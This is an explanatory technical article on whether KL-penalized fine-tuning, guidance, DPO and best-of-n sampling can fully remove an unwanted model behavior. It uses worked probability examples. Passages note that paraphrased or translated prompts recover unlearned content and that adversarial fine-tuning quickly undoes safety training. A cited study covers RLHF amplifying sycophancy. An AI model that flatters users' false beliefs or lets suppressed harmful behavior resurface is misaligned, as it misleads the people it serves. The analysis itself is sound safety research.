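# Can reweighting a pretrained model's outputs fully remove an unwanted behavior?

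## What it means to remove a behavior by reweighting

Generative AI models first learn from very large collections of text or images, in a phase called pretraining. In this phase they also learn things their developers don't want, such as abusive replies, private details about real people, or the style of a living painter. Training a new model without the unwanted material is expensive, so developers usually change the pretrained model instead. Research on such changes goes by several names, including alignment, machine unlearning and concept erasure.

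Two common ways to reweight a pretrained model's outputs are fine-tuning with a KL penalty, which developers use mostly on language models, and guidance, which steers image models while they generate. Both, at least approximately, multiply the probability that the pretrained model gives to each output by an exponential weight that is small for unwanted outputs, then rescale so that the total is one again. Whether this reweighting can remove a behavior fully, or only make it rare, depends on what "fully" means and on a few other definitions, for which a six-row table is enough.

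### A model as a table of probabilities

For a prompt x, a generative model defines a probability p(y|x) for each possible output y, and a program then draws one output at random according to those probabilities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the standard construction for text, which multiplies the probability of the reply's first token (a word or piece of a word) by the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end of the reply.

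The base model is the pretrained model before any reweighting. Suppose a user asks "What do you think of my poem?" and only six replies are possible. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| Reply | Unwanted? | Base model | Tilt, λ = 3 | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed critique | no | 0.500 | 0.5249 | 0.5263 |
| Short praise | no | 0.300 | 0.3150 | 0.3158 |
| Polite refusal | no | 0.150 | 0.1575 | 0.1579 |
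| Mild insult | yes | 0.040 | 0.0021 | 0 |
| Crude insult | yes | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Answer in Latin verse | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unwanted set B contains the two insults, so p(B|x) = 0.05. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. The base model's support is the first five replies.

To tilt the base model, a developer chooses a strength λ and a score r(x,y), here −1 for an insult and 0 for everything else. The exponential tilt is the distribution proportional to p(y|x) exp(λ r(x,y)). With λ = 3, each insult gets the weight exp(−3) ≈ 0.0498 and every other reply gets the weight 1. This reduces the insults' total from 0.05 to 0.00249, so the column now sums to 0.95249. Dividing each entry by that sum gives the tilted probabilities. The residual probability of B is 0.0026. The critique is still five-thirds as likely as the praise, and the Latin verse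 stays at zero because zero times any weight is zero.

Conditioning, the more drastic operation in the last column, sets the probability of B to exactly zero and divides every other probability by 0.95. Even this slightly raises the probabilities of harmless replies, since the total must still be 1. Changes to the probabilities of outputs outside B are called the collateral shift.

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For distributions q and p, it is the average, taken under q, of the log ratio: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For the tilt, the log ratio is 0.0487 on each harmless reply and −2.951 on each insult, so the divergence from the base model is 0.9974 × 0.0487 − 0.0026 × 2.951 ≈ 0.041 nats. For conditioning, it is −log 0.95 ≈ 0.051 nats. If the base model comes first and the conditioned model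 second, the divergence is infinite, because the base model produces insults and the conditioned model gives them zero probability.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) treats conditioning as the ideal for anyone who needs a guarantee, because the conditioned distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model among all distributions that never produce a forbidden output. A model that answered every request with short praise would also never insult anyone, but in the table's example its divergence from the base model would be −log 0.3 ≈ 1.2 nats, more than twenty times that of the conditioned distribution.

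A tilt with finite scores never reaches that ideal if B starts with positive probability. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) call an alignment method support-preserving if every output that was possible before is still possible afterwards, and they count exponential tilts among such methods. They prove that if the base model gives harmful outputs positive probability on some prompt, so does the realigned model. The new probability of B is a sum of old probabilities multiplied by positive weights, so it cannot be zero if any of those old probabilities is positive. The theorem is close to a restatement of its assumption, and it does not quantify how much probability remains.

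### Why fine-tuning and guidance both count

In penalized fine-tuning, the developer continues to train the model so that its outputs earn a high score, but subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base model. The penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well. The distribution that best balances score against penalty is exactly an exponential tilt of the base model, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves and the next section derives. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as a prior belief about what to write, the score as evidence, and the fine-tuned model as an approximation of the updated belief. Finite evidence can make a possibility very improbable but cannot rule it out. The fine-tuned model is only an approximation because a given network may not be able to represent the ideal distribution.

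Guidance works on diffusion models, which build an image out of random noise in many small steps, using a network to predict how to change the picture at each step. To steer away from a concept, the sampler computes one prediction with the concept in the prompt and one without it, then moves against the difference, multiplied by a guidance scale η. The difference points toward images that the concept makes more likely, so repeatedly moving against it lowers an image's probability by a factor that grows with how well the image fits the concept. This is approximately a tilt with fit to the concept as a negative score.

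*TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) makes the tilt an explicit goal for image models. It penalizes an image according to how strongly a separate image-and-text network associates it with the forbidden concept, and applies no penalty below a threshold. Images under the threshold keep their relative odds, as the critique and the praise do in the table. *TILDE* reaches this target by fine-tuning, so the same tilt can be the goal of changing a model's weights or of reweighting its outputs.

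### Why exact zeros need a mask or a filter

Language models have full support because of their last layer. At each step the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probabilities come out as 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The negative score still yields a positive probability, since the exponential of any finite number is above zero. A reply's probability is a product of such terms, so it is positive as well. With 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of length twenty, by Hydari and Iqbal's count, and softmax gives every one of them some chance. (A computer may round the smallest of these chances to zero,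 but no one designs a safeguard around rounding.)

Fine-tuning changes the scores and leaves the softmax in place. Kim and colleagues conclude that "fine-tuning can never fully eliminate any sequence".

Exact zeros come from a step after the softmax. Many deployed systems already use top-k sampling, which keeps the k most likely tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales. With k = 3, the probability of the last token in the four-token example drops to zero and the others rise to 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145. But top-k sampling removes unlikely tokens whether or not they are wanted, and it keeps an unwanted token when the prompt makes that token likely.

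A mask that deletes chosen tokens is more direct, but it does not reproduce conditioning. Suppose a reply has two tokens. The first is "quite" or "rather", each with probability 0.5. The second is "bad" with probability 0.9 after "quite" and 0.1 after "rather"; otherwise it is "good". Deleting "bad" at the second step leaves "quite good" and "rather good" at 0.5 each, because the mask does not change the probabilities of the first token. Conditioning on the absence of "bad" gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, because it removes most of the replies that begin with "quite".

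Rejection sampling produces the correct distribution. The system draws complete replies from the base model, discards any that fall in B, and returns the first acceptable one. This takes 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 draws on average in the poem example, but far more on prompts where nearly every draw is unacceptable. It also requires a test that recognizes B without error, and nobody has such a test for "an insult" or "dangerous advice". Developers also can't, in general, train the filter's effect into the model. Kim and colleagues prove, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, that for some efficient models and some easily checked constraints, no efficient token-by-token model matches the conditioned distribution. In their construction, outputs encode hard puzzles with proposed solutions, so a model that put probability only on correct solutions could be used to find out which puzzles are solvable.

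### Four standards of "fully removed"

If exact zero on every prompt were the only standard, softmax would settle the matter. Researchers and developers use the word "removed" for at least four other things:

- Zero on ordinary prompts: the behavior never occurs in response to what people normally type.
- Negligible on every prompt: p(B|x) stays below some tiny bound for anything a user can write, including prompts designed to bring the behavior out.
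- No quick return: the behavior stays away after a modest amount of further training.
- Equality with a retain-only model: the result matches a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, formalize the retain-only standard. Training involves chance, so a training procedure produces a distribution over models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution as training on the retained data alone, and approximate if a chosen distance between the two distributions stays within a tolerance. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for unlearning in this sense. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, makes a related distinction between methods meant to remove knowledge and methods meant only to keep it out of the outputs.

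Success on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of success on unusual ones. A filter with a complete list of English insults removes every insult from English replies but does not block insults in Portuguese. Yoon and colleagues report the same weakness in unlearning methods for language models, where paraphrasing or translating a question is often enough to recover content that had seemed to be removed.

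A behavior can also be very rare and still come back quickly with retraining. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then trained them to suppress some of those facts while freezing the lower layers, so that the facts were certain to remain in the models. Kaleem also trained comparison models that had never seen the facts. Answer accuracy did not distinguish the suppressed models from the never-taught ones on the original questions or on paraphrases, with scores between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 means no difference. Kaleem then retrained the models on half of the suppressed people and tested them on the other half. The suppressed models recovered more than the never-taught ones, with scores of 0.65 to 0.80 on the same scale. Paraphrases are only a small part of what a user could write, and the models had at most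 596 million parameters. But the pattern also appears in other models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps.

If a removed behavior returns slowly during fine-tuning, that doesn't prove the model resembles one that never saw the data. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on filtered data with one trained on the unfiltered data. They rewrote the unfiltered model's weights without changing its outputs. The median number of updates it needed to reach 60% training accuracy on the filtered topic rose from 125 to 225, exceeding the filtered model's 150. Each median comes from only three runs, but one counterexample is enough to refute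 the inference. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) deliberately slow the behavior's return by training a model so that harmful fine-tuning wrecks its general abilities, an effect that missing data alone would not produce.

The result of Rosati and colleagues also shows a limit of what reweighting can describe. Two models with identical p(y|x) on every prompt may relearn a behavior at different speeds, so output probabilities alone cannot determine whether it will return after further training.

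The standards also can't be ranked with the retain-only model as the strictest. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retain-only model may still give the "forgotten" answer if the same information appears in the retained data. Pushing a probability toward zero can also overshoot, making the answer less likely than it would be in a model that never learned it. On the larger of Kaleem's models, the never-taught version gave the correct birth city an average log-probability of −11.4 nats, while the suppressed versions averaged about −70.

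### How small is small enough

A log-probability of −70 nats is a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³¹. If people used the model a billion times a day for a century, there would be fewer than 4 × 10¹³ uses, and the expected number of occurrences would be around 10⁻¹⁷. Full support is not a practical concern at that level. Whether a residual probability matters in practice depends on how it compares with the number of times people use the model.

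*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes why it is hard to judge from tests whether a behavior has been removed. Evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions. If query i produces the behavior with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one occurrence in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). When all the probabilities equal some small p, this is close to 1 − exp(−np), which depends only on the product np.

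In the poem example, the tilt with λ = 3 leaves p = 0.0026. A thousand requests would then produce 2.6 insults on average, and at least one with probability 0.93. Raising λ to 10 lowers p to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. A test of a thousand requests would almost certainly miss the behavior at that rate, but a billion requests would still produce about 2,400 insults. To keep the chance of even one insult in a million requests below 1%, p would have to be about 10⁻⁸ or less. In practice p varies across prompts, and Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. An average over ordinary prompts can therefore look safe even when a handful of unusual prompts cause most of the failures.

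## How a KL penalty turns fine-tuning into an exponential tilt

In the poem example, the strength λ was an arbitrary choice. In penalized fine-tuning, developers set it indirectly, by deciding how heavily to penalize movement away from the base model. The score r(x,y), which most papers call the reward, usually comes from a second network trained on human judgments or from an automatic check. For a prompt x and a coefficient β above zero, the goal is the distribution q over replies with the highest value of

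J(q) = Σ q(y) r(x,y) − β KL(q‖p).

The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes departures from the base model, more heavily when β is larger.

### The derivation

Finding the optimum takes some rearranging and one inequality. Writing out the KL divergence gives

J(q) = Σ q(y) [ r(x,y) − β log( q(y) / p(y|x) ) ].

Since r(x,y) equals β log exp(r(x,y)/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm:

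J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / [ p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ] ).

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the expression in square brackets summed to one over all replies. It generally doesn't, so let Z(x) be its sum and divide by it:

t(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

This is the exponential tilt with λ = 1/β. Putting Z(x) t(y|x) in place of the square brackets gives

J(q) = β log Z(x) − β KL(q‖t).

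The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are the same. So t is the unique optimum, where the objective equals β log Z(x), and any other distribution q gives a value lower by exactly β KL(q‖t).

Real networks can represent only some distributions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) stresses that, among those, the one with the highest J also has the smallest KL(q‖t). Penalized fine-tuning therefore amounts to matching a target distribution, whether or not the network can reach it.

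Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the tilted distribution, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels. So scoring insults −1 and everything else 0 gives the same tilt as scoring insults 0 and everything else 1.

### An example with three replies

Suppose a user asks a factual question and only three replies are possible. The base probabilities and scores are invented.

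| Reply | Score | Base model | Tilt, β = 1 | Tilt, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7568 | 0.98549 |
| Vague answer | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2227 | 0.01444 |
| Insult | −1 | 0.1 | 0.0205 | 0.00007 |

At β = 1 the weights are 2.718, 1 and 0.368. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 1.359, 0.400 and 0.037, which sum to Z = 1.796. At β = 0.25 the weights are 54.6, 1 and 0.018, and Z = 27.70.

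The base model has an average reward of 0.4 and a KL penalty of zero, so J = 0.4. At β = 1, the maximum of J is log 1.796 ≈ 0.586. The base model falls short of this by 0.186, which matches KL(p‖t) computed directly from the table.

With these numbers, large relative errors in the probabilities of rare replies barely change the objective. At β = 0.25 the optimum is 0.830. A model that always gives the correct answer has J = 1 − 0.25 log 2 ≈ 0.827, only 0.004 below the optimum. A model that insults the user 1% of the time and keeps the other two replies in the tilt's proportions has a KL divergence from the tilt of 0.01 log(0.01/0.000066) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999934) ≈ 0.040 nats, so its J is 0.010 below the optimum. It produces insults about 150 times as often as the tilt does, yet it achieves 98% of the possible improvement over the base model. The loss is small because KL(q‖t) weights each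 log ratio by the trained model's own probability, which is low for rare replies.

### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning approaches the tilt by trial and error. The model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the weights. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip the reward model and the trial and error. DPO needs only pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred.

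DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model of such choices, in which the probability that a person prefers reply y₁ to y₂ is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between their rewards. Taking the logarithm of the tilt formula and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log( t(y|x) / p(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for both replies, so it cancels from the difference and doesn't have to be computed. It is a sum over every possible reply, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. In the example at β = 1, the tilt multiplies the correct answer's probability by 1.514 and the insult's by 0.205. The log of the ratio between these factors is 2, the difference between the two replies' scores.

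DPO substitutes the model being trained for t in this equation and adjusts its weights until the resulting reward differences fit the human labels as well as possible. The best fit is the same tilt that reinforcement learning aims for, provided that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the network can represent the tilt, and there are enough comparisons.

With limited data, DPO can also miss that target. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) prove matching upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained model falls short in J. Both bounds depend on how well the chosen comparisons determine the model's parameters. This is a serious limitation for a rare behavior, because developers typically collect pairs by sampling from the starting model, and a reply with probability 10⁻⁶ will almost never be in the data. In *Reducing the Probability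 of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) warn that DPO may fail to suppress undesirable outputs that are missing from its training data. When it does fail, more of B survives than the formula predicts.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection draws n replies from the base model and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. Let F(y) be the probability that a base-model reply scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, if no two replies tie, the system returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. With n = 4, the three replies in the example get probabilities of 0.9375, 0.0624 and 0.0001. The system returns the insult only if all four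 draws are insults.

These numbers are close to those of the tilt at β = 0.25. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a general formula, equivalent to the shortfall identity, for the distance between best-of-n and the tilt. In the example, best-of-4 falls short by 0.011.

Unlike a tilt, best-of-n can't raise any reply's probability more than n-fold. The system can return a reply only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. If the highest-scoring reply has a base probability of 10⁻⁶, best-of-100 can raise it to at most 10⁻⁴, while a tilt with a small enough β can bring that reply's probability arbitrarily close to one. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n's KL divergence from the base model is also bounded, by log n − (n−1)/n, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value.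 For n = 4 the bound is 0.636 nats, and the actual divergence in the example is 0.473.

According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), when scores vary continuously, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a reply y by n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(y) is the percentile rank of the reply's score. Since F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ = exp((n−1) log F(y)), this is also an exponential tilt, with strength n − 1 and score log F(y). Best-of-n therefore resembles the reward tilt to the extent that the reward behaves like log F(y). In an example plotted in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the two differ clearly until n reaches about 50. The paper's softened version picks one of the n draws at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the score, and its KL distance from the exact tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Another variant, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large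 Language Models* (2025), draws n from a Poisson distribution and almost matches the tilt's trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Dymetman traces the KL-penalized objective to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007. Researchers who applied it to sequence models in 2017 called it "conservative fine-tuning", and it became part of the standard recipe for learning from human feedback in 2019. The Bayesian reading came in 2022, when *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* equated training with variational inference, a standard technique for approximating an updated belief.

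The Bayesian reading also separates two ways for fine-tuning to fail. The reward may not capture what developers want, which makes the tilted distribution the wrong target, or the fine-tuned model may approximate the right target badly. The rest of this section takes the reward as given and covers only the approximation.

### How far trained models are from the tilt

Measuring the gap exactly requires Z(x), so exact figures come from toy models. For full-size models the evidence is indirect. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares its own algorithm with the widely used PPO on summarization and dialogue, using the same objective for both. As the researchers varied the penalty, both algorithms produced nearly the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence. This suggests the choice of algorithm matters less than the objective, although both could be missing the optimum by a similar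 amount.

A comparison with best-of-n suggests that trained models do miss the tilt. No distribution can have a higher average reward than the tilt at the same KL divergence, since its J would then exceed the maximum. Yet Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n achieved better trade-offs than penalized reinforcement learning. This evidence isn't conclusive, because those studies measured how often a reply beat the base model's reply, which differs slightly from average reward.

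There are four main reasons for a gap, and they do not all push the probability of B in the same direction.

In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) observe that developers rarely train models to convergence. If training starts at the base model and stops before reaching the tilted distribution, more of B will usually remain than the formula predicts.

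An interrupted run may still resemble a weaker tilt. In an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The 2022 paper on the Bayesian view listed this pattern as unexplained by its account, but a simple calculation reproduces it. If the base model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, a tilt of strength λ raises the average score by λs² and produces a KL divergence of λ²s²/2 nats. The increase in score therefore equals s√(2 KL), so a series of increasingly strong tilts would produce the observed pattern, though other training paths could too.

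Stopping early matters most when β is small, which is also when the formula gives B the lowest probability. Zhao and colleagues found that runs with weaker penalties took longer to converge and were still improving noticeably between the second and fourth passes through the training prompts.

**On-policy reinforcement learning trains only on replies the current model generates.** It directly lowers an insult's probability only when the model produces that insult. Otherwise, the probability falls only if other replies gain probability or the network generalizes from similar insults. As insults become rarer, the training signal against them weakens.

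An example with two outputs illustrates the slowdown. One output is unwanted, with probability b and reward −1, and the other has reward 0. Each has its own adjustable softmax score, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward without a penalty. Then b falls at a rate of 2b²(1 − b)² per unit of training time, so for small b it is about 1/(2T) after time T. Going from one in a thousand to one in a million takes about a thousand times as long as reaching one in a thousand. A KL penalty slows the fall further as b approaches the tilt's value. Practical optimizers rescale gradients and may do better, but they also have to estimate the gradient from samples, few of which contain the unwanted output.

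Zhao and colleagues observed a similar stall in a real network. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the exact probability that a continuation contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Two standard algorithms reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. The experiment had no KL penalty, so the optimum would put all probability on the highest-scoring continuations. Any probability left on badly scored ones was therefore approximation error.

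The researchers' own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-scoring outputs so that the main model can learn to avoid them. It kept lowering the probability of the listed words throughout training and reached a much lower final level, with nearly the same average reward. In larger tests with a KL penalty, on models of 135 million and about one billion parameters, RePULSe also achieved better trade-offs between J and the frequency of very low-scoring replies. By the shortfall identity, J measures distance from the tilt, so these results agree with the 1% insult example in showing that models about equally far from the tilt overall can differ in how much of B they keep. Ordinary on-policy training errs toward keeping more of B than the tilt does.

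The formula defines a separate tilt for every prompt, but the network uses one set of weights for all of them. Suppression learned on one prompt may carry over to prompts the developers never tried, or it may fail to carry over to a prompt with unusual wording. As a result, fine-tuning can leave more or less of B than the formula predicts. The formula also treats each reply as a whole, whereas fine-tuning may mostly change the network's probabilities for the first few tokens.

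When a network can't represent its target, training can also concentrate its probability on a few outputs, as Dymetman's toy model shows. The outputs are the 27 possible sequences of three tokens from a three-token vocabulary, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. About 35% of the base model's outputs are valid. The trained model's third token depends only on its second, so the model can't directly match the third to the first. As β approaches zero, the ideal tilt converges to the base model conditioned on validity, which spreads its probability over all nine valid sequences. The trained model instead put 97% of its probability on three sequences at λ = 5, and 97% on a single sequence at λ = 10. Nearly all its outputs were valid, as the objective requires.

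The final total variation distance from the conditioned distribution was about 0.67, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they have no outputs in common. The same restricted model could have come within 0.37. Dymetman computed every probability and gradient exactly, so the difference isn't due to sampling noise. When β is small, a slight gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety, and a network can learn to repeat one safe reply more easily than to reproduce a whole distribution of safe replies. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction for language models, not a theorem. In such a case, B may become very rare while the collateral shift is far larger than the formula predicts.

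**Some training uses little or no KL penalty.** Most often this is reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, where some researchers argue that the penalty is too conservative. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most practical methods still include a penalty toward some reference model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) discusses how, when developers do include a penalty, they often estimate it from samples and clip extreme values, so the objective they optimize differs somewhat from J.

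With β = 0, if several replies share the top score, every distribution over those replies is optimal, including one that always gives the same reply. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyzes which of these distributions training reaches, in a simplified model where each type of answer has its own softmax score. If one correct type starts out more likely than every other correct type, training eventually gives it all the probability, even though the reward doesn't favor it. If the behavior is scored accurately, training in the limit leaves less of B than any positive β would, but it also removes nearly all variety among acceptable replies. A finite run can still stall well before that limit, as the DistilGPT2 experiment did.

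Restoring the penalty late in training does not necessarily repair the damage. *ARMOR* (2026) took a model at the stage where further optimization begins to hurt and resumed training with different KL coefficients. Without a penalty, performance on validation problems declined immediately. A penalty made training more stable but limited further improvement, and a strong one pulled the model back toward its weaker starting point.

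Nicolicioiu and colleagues still consider the tilt a reasonable approximation for models trained without an explicit penalty, since a short run starting from the base model tends to stay close to it. But such a run has no β from which to calculate λ. Its effective strength depends on the learning rate and number of updates, and researchers have to infer it from how far the model's outputs have moved.

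## How much probability the unwanted behavior keeps

If fine-tuning reaches the exponential tilt exactly, the remaining probability of B depends only on how often the base model produced B and on the weights derived from the scores. Until the next section, we assume that the score is correct, meaning that every unwanted reply scores lower than every acceptable one.

### The odds formula

For a prompt x, let u be the average weight exp(r(x,y)/β) among the unwanted replies that the base model produces, and let v be the average weight among its acceptable replies. Before rescaling, B has a total of p(B|x) u, and the other replies together have (1 − p(B|x)) v. Dividing both totals by Z(x) turns them into the tilt's probabilities, t(B|x) and 1 − t(B|x). Z(x) cancels from their ratio, which leaves

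t(B|x) / (1 − t(B|x)) = [ p(B|x) / (1 − p(B|x)) ] × u/v.

The left side is the odds of B after the tilt, and the term in square brackets is the odds before it, so the tilt multiplies the odds by u/v. If every acceptable reply scores exactly Δ more than every unwanted one, that factor is exp(−Δ/β). In the poem example, Δ is 1 and λ = 1/β is 3, so the odds fall from 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.0526 to 0.0526 × 0.0498 ≈ 0.0026, which matches the table.

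Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an equivalent formula for the difference in probability:

t(B|x) − p(B|x) = p(B|x) (1 − p(B|x)) (u − v) / Z(x).

They use it to study when fine-tuning makes a model agree more often with a user's false beliefs. Under a correct score, u is smaller than v, so the probability of B always falls. For rare behaviors, the odds are easier to work with than differences in probability, because falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ and from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻²⁰ are almost the same size but have very different consequences for a widely used model.

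When scores vary within B, u is an average of weights, and computing it from the average score instead can badly underestimate it. Suppose acceptable replies score 0, half of the unwanted ones score −2 and the other half −6, and β = 0.5. The average gap is 4, which gives a factor of exp(−8) ≈ 0.00034. The true factor is the average of exp(−4) and exp(−12), or about 0.0092, which is 27 times as large. Nearly all of the unwanted probability that remains is on the replies that score −2. If Δ is the smallest gap between any acceptable reply and any unwanted one, reweighting multiplies the odds of an unwanted reply by at most exp(−Δ/β).

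### One percent and a gap of two

Suppose the base model produces B with probability 1% and the gap is 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2 means people prefer the acceptable reply 1/(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 88% of the time. The base odds are 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.0101, and the odds formula gives the following values.

| β | Factor on the odds | Residual probability | Expected events in a billion uses | KL divergence from base model (nats) |
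|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1,365,000 | 0.0060 |
| 0.5 | 0.0183 | 1.85 × 10⁻⁴ | 185,000 | 0.0091 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 459 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.02 | 0.0101 |
| Conditioning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |

At β = 0.5, about 1.85 replies in 10,000 are still unwanted, so a billion uses would produce about 185,000 of them. At β = 0.1, about 2 replies in 100 billion are unwanted, and a billion uses would have roughly a 2% chance of producing one. The numbers fall this quickly because halving β squares the factor. A developer would need β = 2/log(0.0101/10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.124 to expect one unwanted reply in a billion uses.

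Widening the gap has the same effect as lowering β, because the formula depends only on the ratio Δ/β. If people preferred the acceptable reply 99.9% of the time, the gap would be log 999 ≈ 6.9. Even at β = 0.5, the residual probability would then be about 10⁻⁸, or ten occurrences in a billion uses.

For the same reason, a published KL coefficient means little without the scale of the scores. In the larger experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the coefficient was 0.2 for one model, where a reply counted as bad if it scored below −5, and 2 for the other, where the threshold was −7. Compared with an acceptable reply that scores 0, a reply at the threshold has a Δ/β of 25 for the first model and 3.5 for the second. The ideal tilt would multiply its odds relative to the acceptable reply by about 10⁻¹¹ for the first model and 0.03 for the second. Zhao and colleagues chose high coefficients so that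 training could come close to convergence on a limited budget.

The event counts in the table assume that every prompt has p(B|x) = 1% and that nobody searches for worse prompts or retries until the behavior appears. A later section considers searching and retrying. The counts also assume that the model has reached its tilt, but on-policy training often fails to bring rare outputs to their tilted probabilities.

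Some training algorithms change the gap as they go. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, generates a group of replies to each prompt and rescales their rewards to a common mean and spread. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what this does to a pass/fail reward, ignoring GRPO's limits on update size and letting the model represent any distribution. If s is the success rate after the previous round, the next round's optimum has failure odds equal to the base model's odds times

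exp( −1 / (β √(s(1 − s) + ε)) ),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is the odds formula with a gap of 1/√(s(1 − s) + ε) in place of the original gap of 1. The effective gap is about 2 when half the replies succeed and about 10 when 99% do.

With a 1% failure rate, β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives a failure probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ after one round and less than 10⁻¹³⁰ after two. The probability never reaches zero because ε limits the effective gap to 1/√ε ≈ 316. But the second round is unrealistic because GRPO has to estimate s from the replies in each group. If none of them fails, they all have the same reward and the rescaled rewards are all zero. At a failure rate of 4.4 × 10⁻⁷, only about seven in a million groups of sixteen replies would contain a failure.

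### What exact removal costs

Removing B exactly incurs only a small KL penalty when B is rare, even though the penalty pulls the model back toward a distribution that includes B. Conditioning on acceptable replies divides the probability of each one by 1 − p(B|x), so the log ratio to the base model is −log(1 − p(B|x)) for every reply the conditioned model can produce. The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio, so it equals the same constant. For p(B|x) = 1%, it is −log 0.99 ≈ 0.0101 nats. The table shows that a tilt with β = 0.2 already has a KL divergence almost that large.

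Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, note that 1 − p(B|x) is also the base model's acceptance rate, the share of its replies that a filter rejecting B would let through. Removing B therefore changes the model's output distribution only slightly on prompts where the base model rarely misbehaves, and more on other prompts. If half of the base model's replies to a prompt are unwanted, the conditioned model's KL divergence from the base model is 0.69 nats. If 99% are unwanted, it is 4.6 nats.

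The objective J also shows how little separates conditioning from the optimum. Let acceptable replies score 0 and unwanted ones −2, with p(B|x) = 1% and β = 0.5:

- The base model has an average reward of −0.02 and no penalty, so J = −0.02000.
- The tilt has J = 0.5 × log(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(−4)) ≈ −0.00493.
- Conditioning has an average reward of 0 and a penalty of 0.5 × 0.01005, so J ≈ −0.00503.

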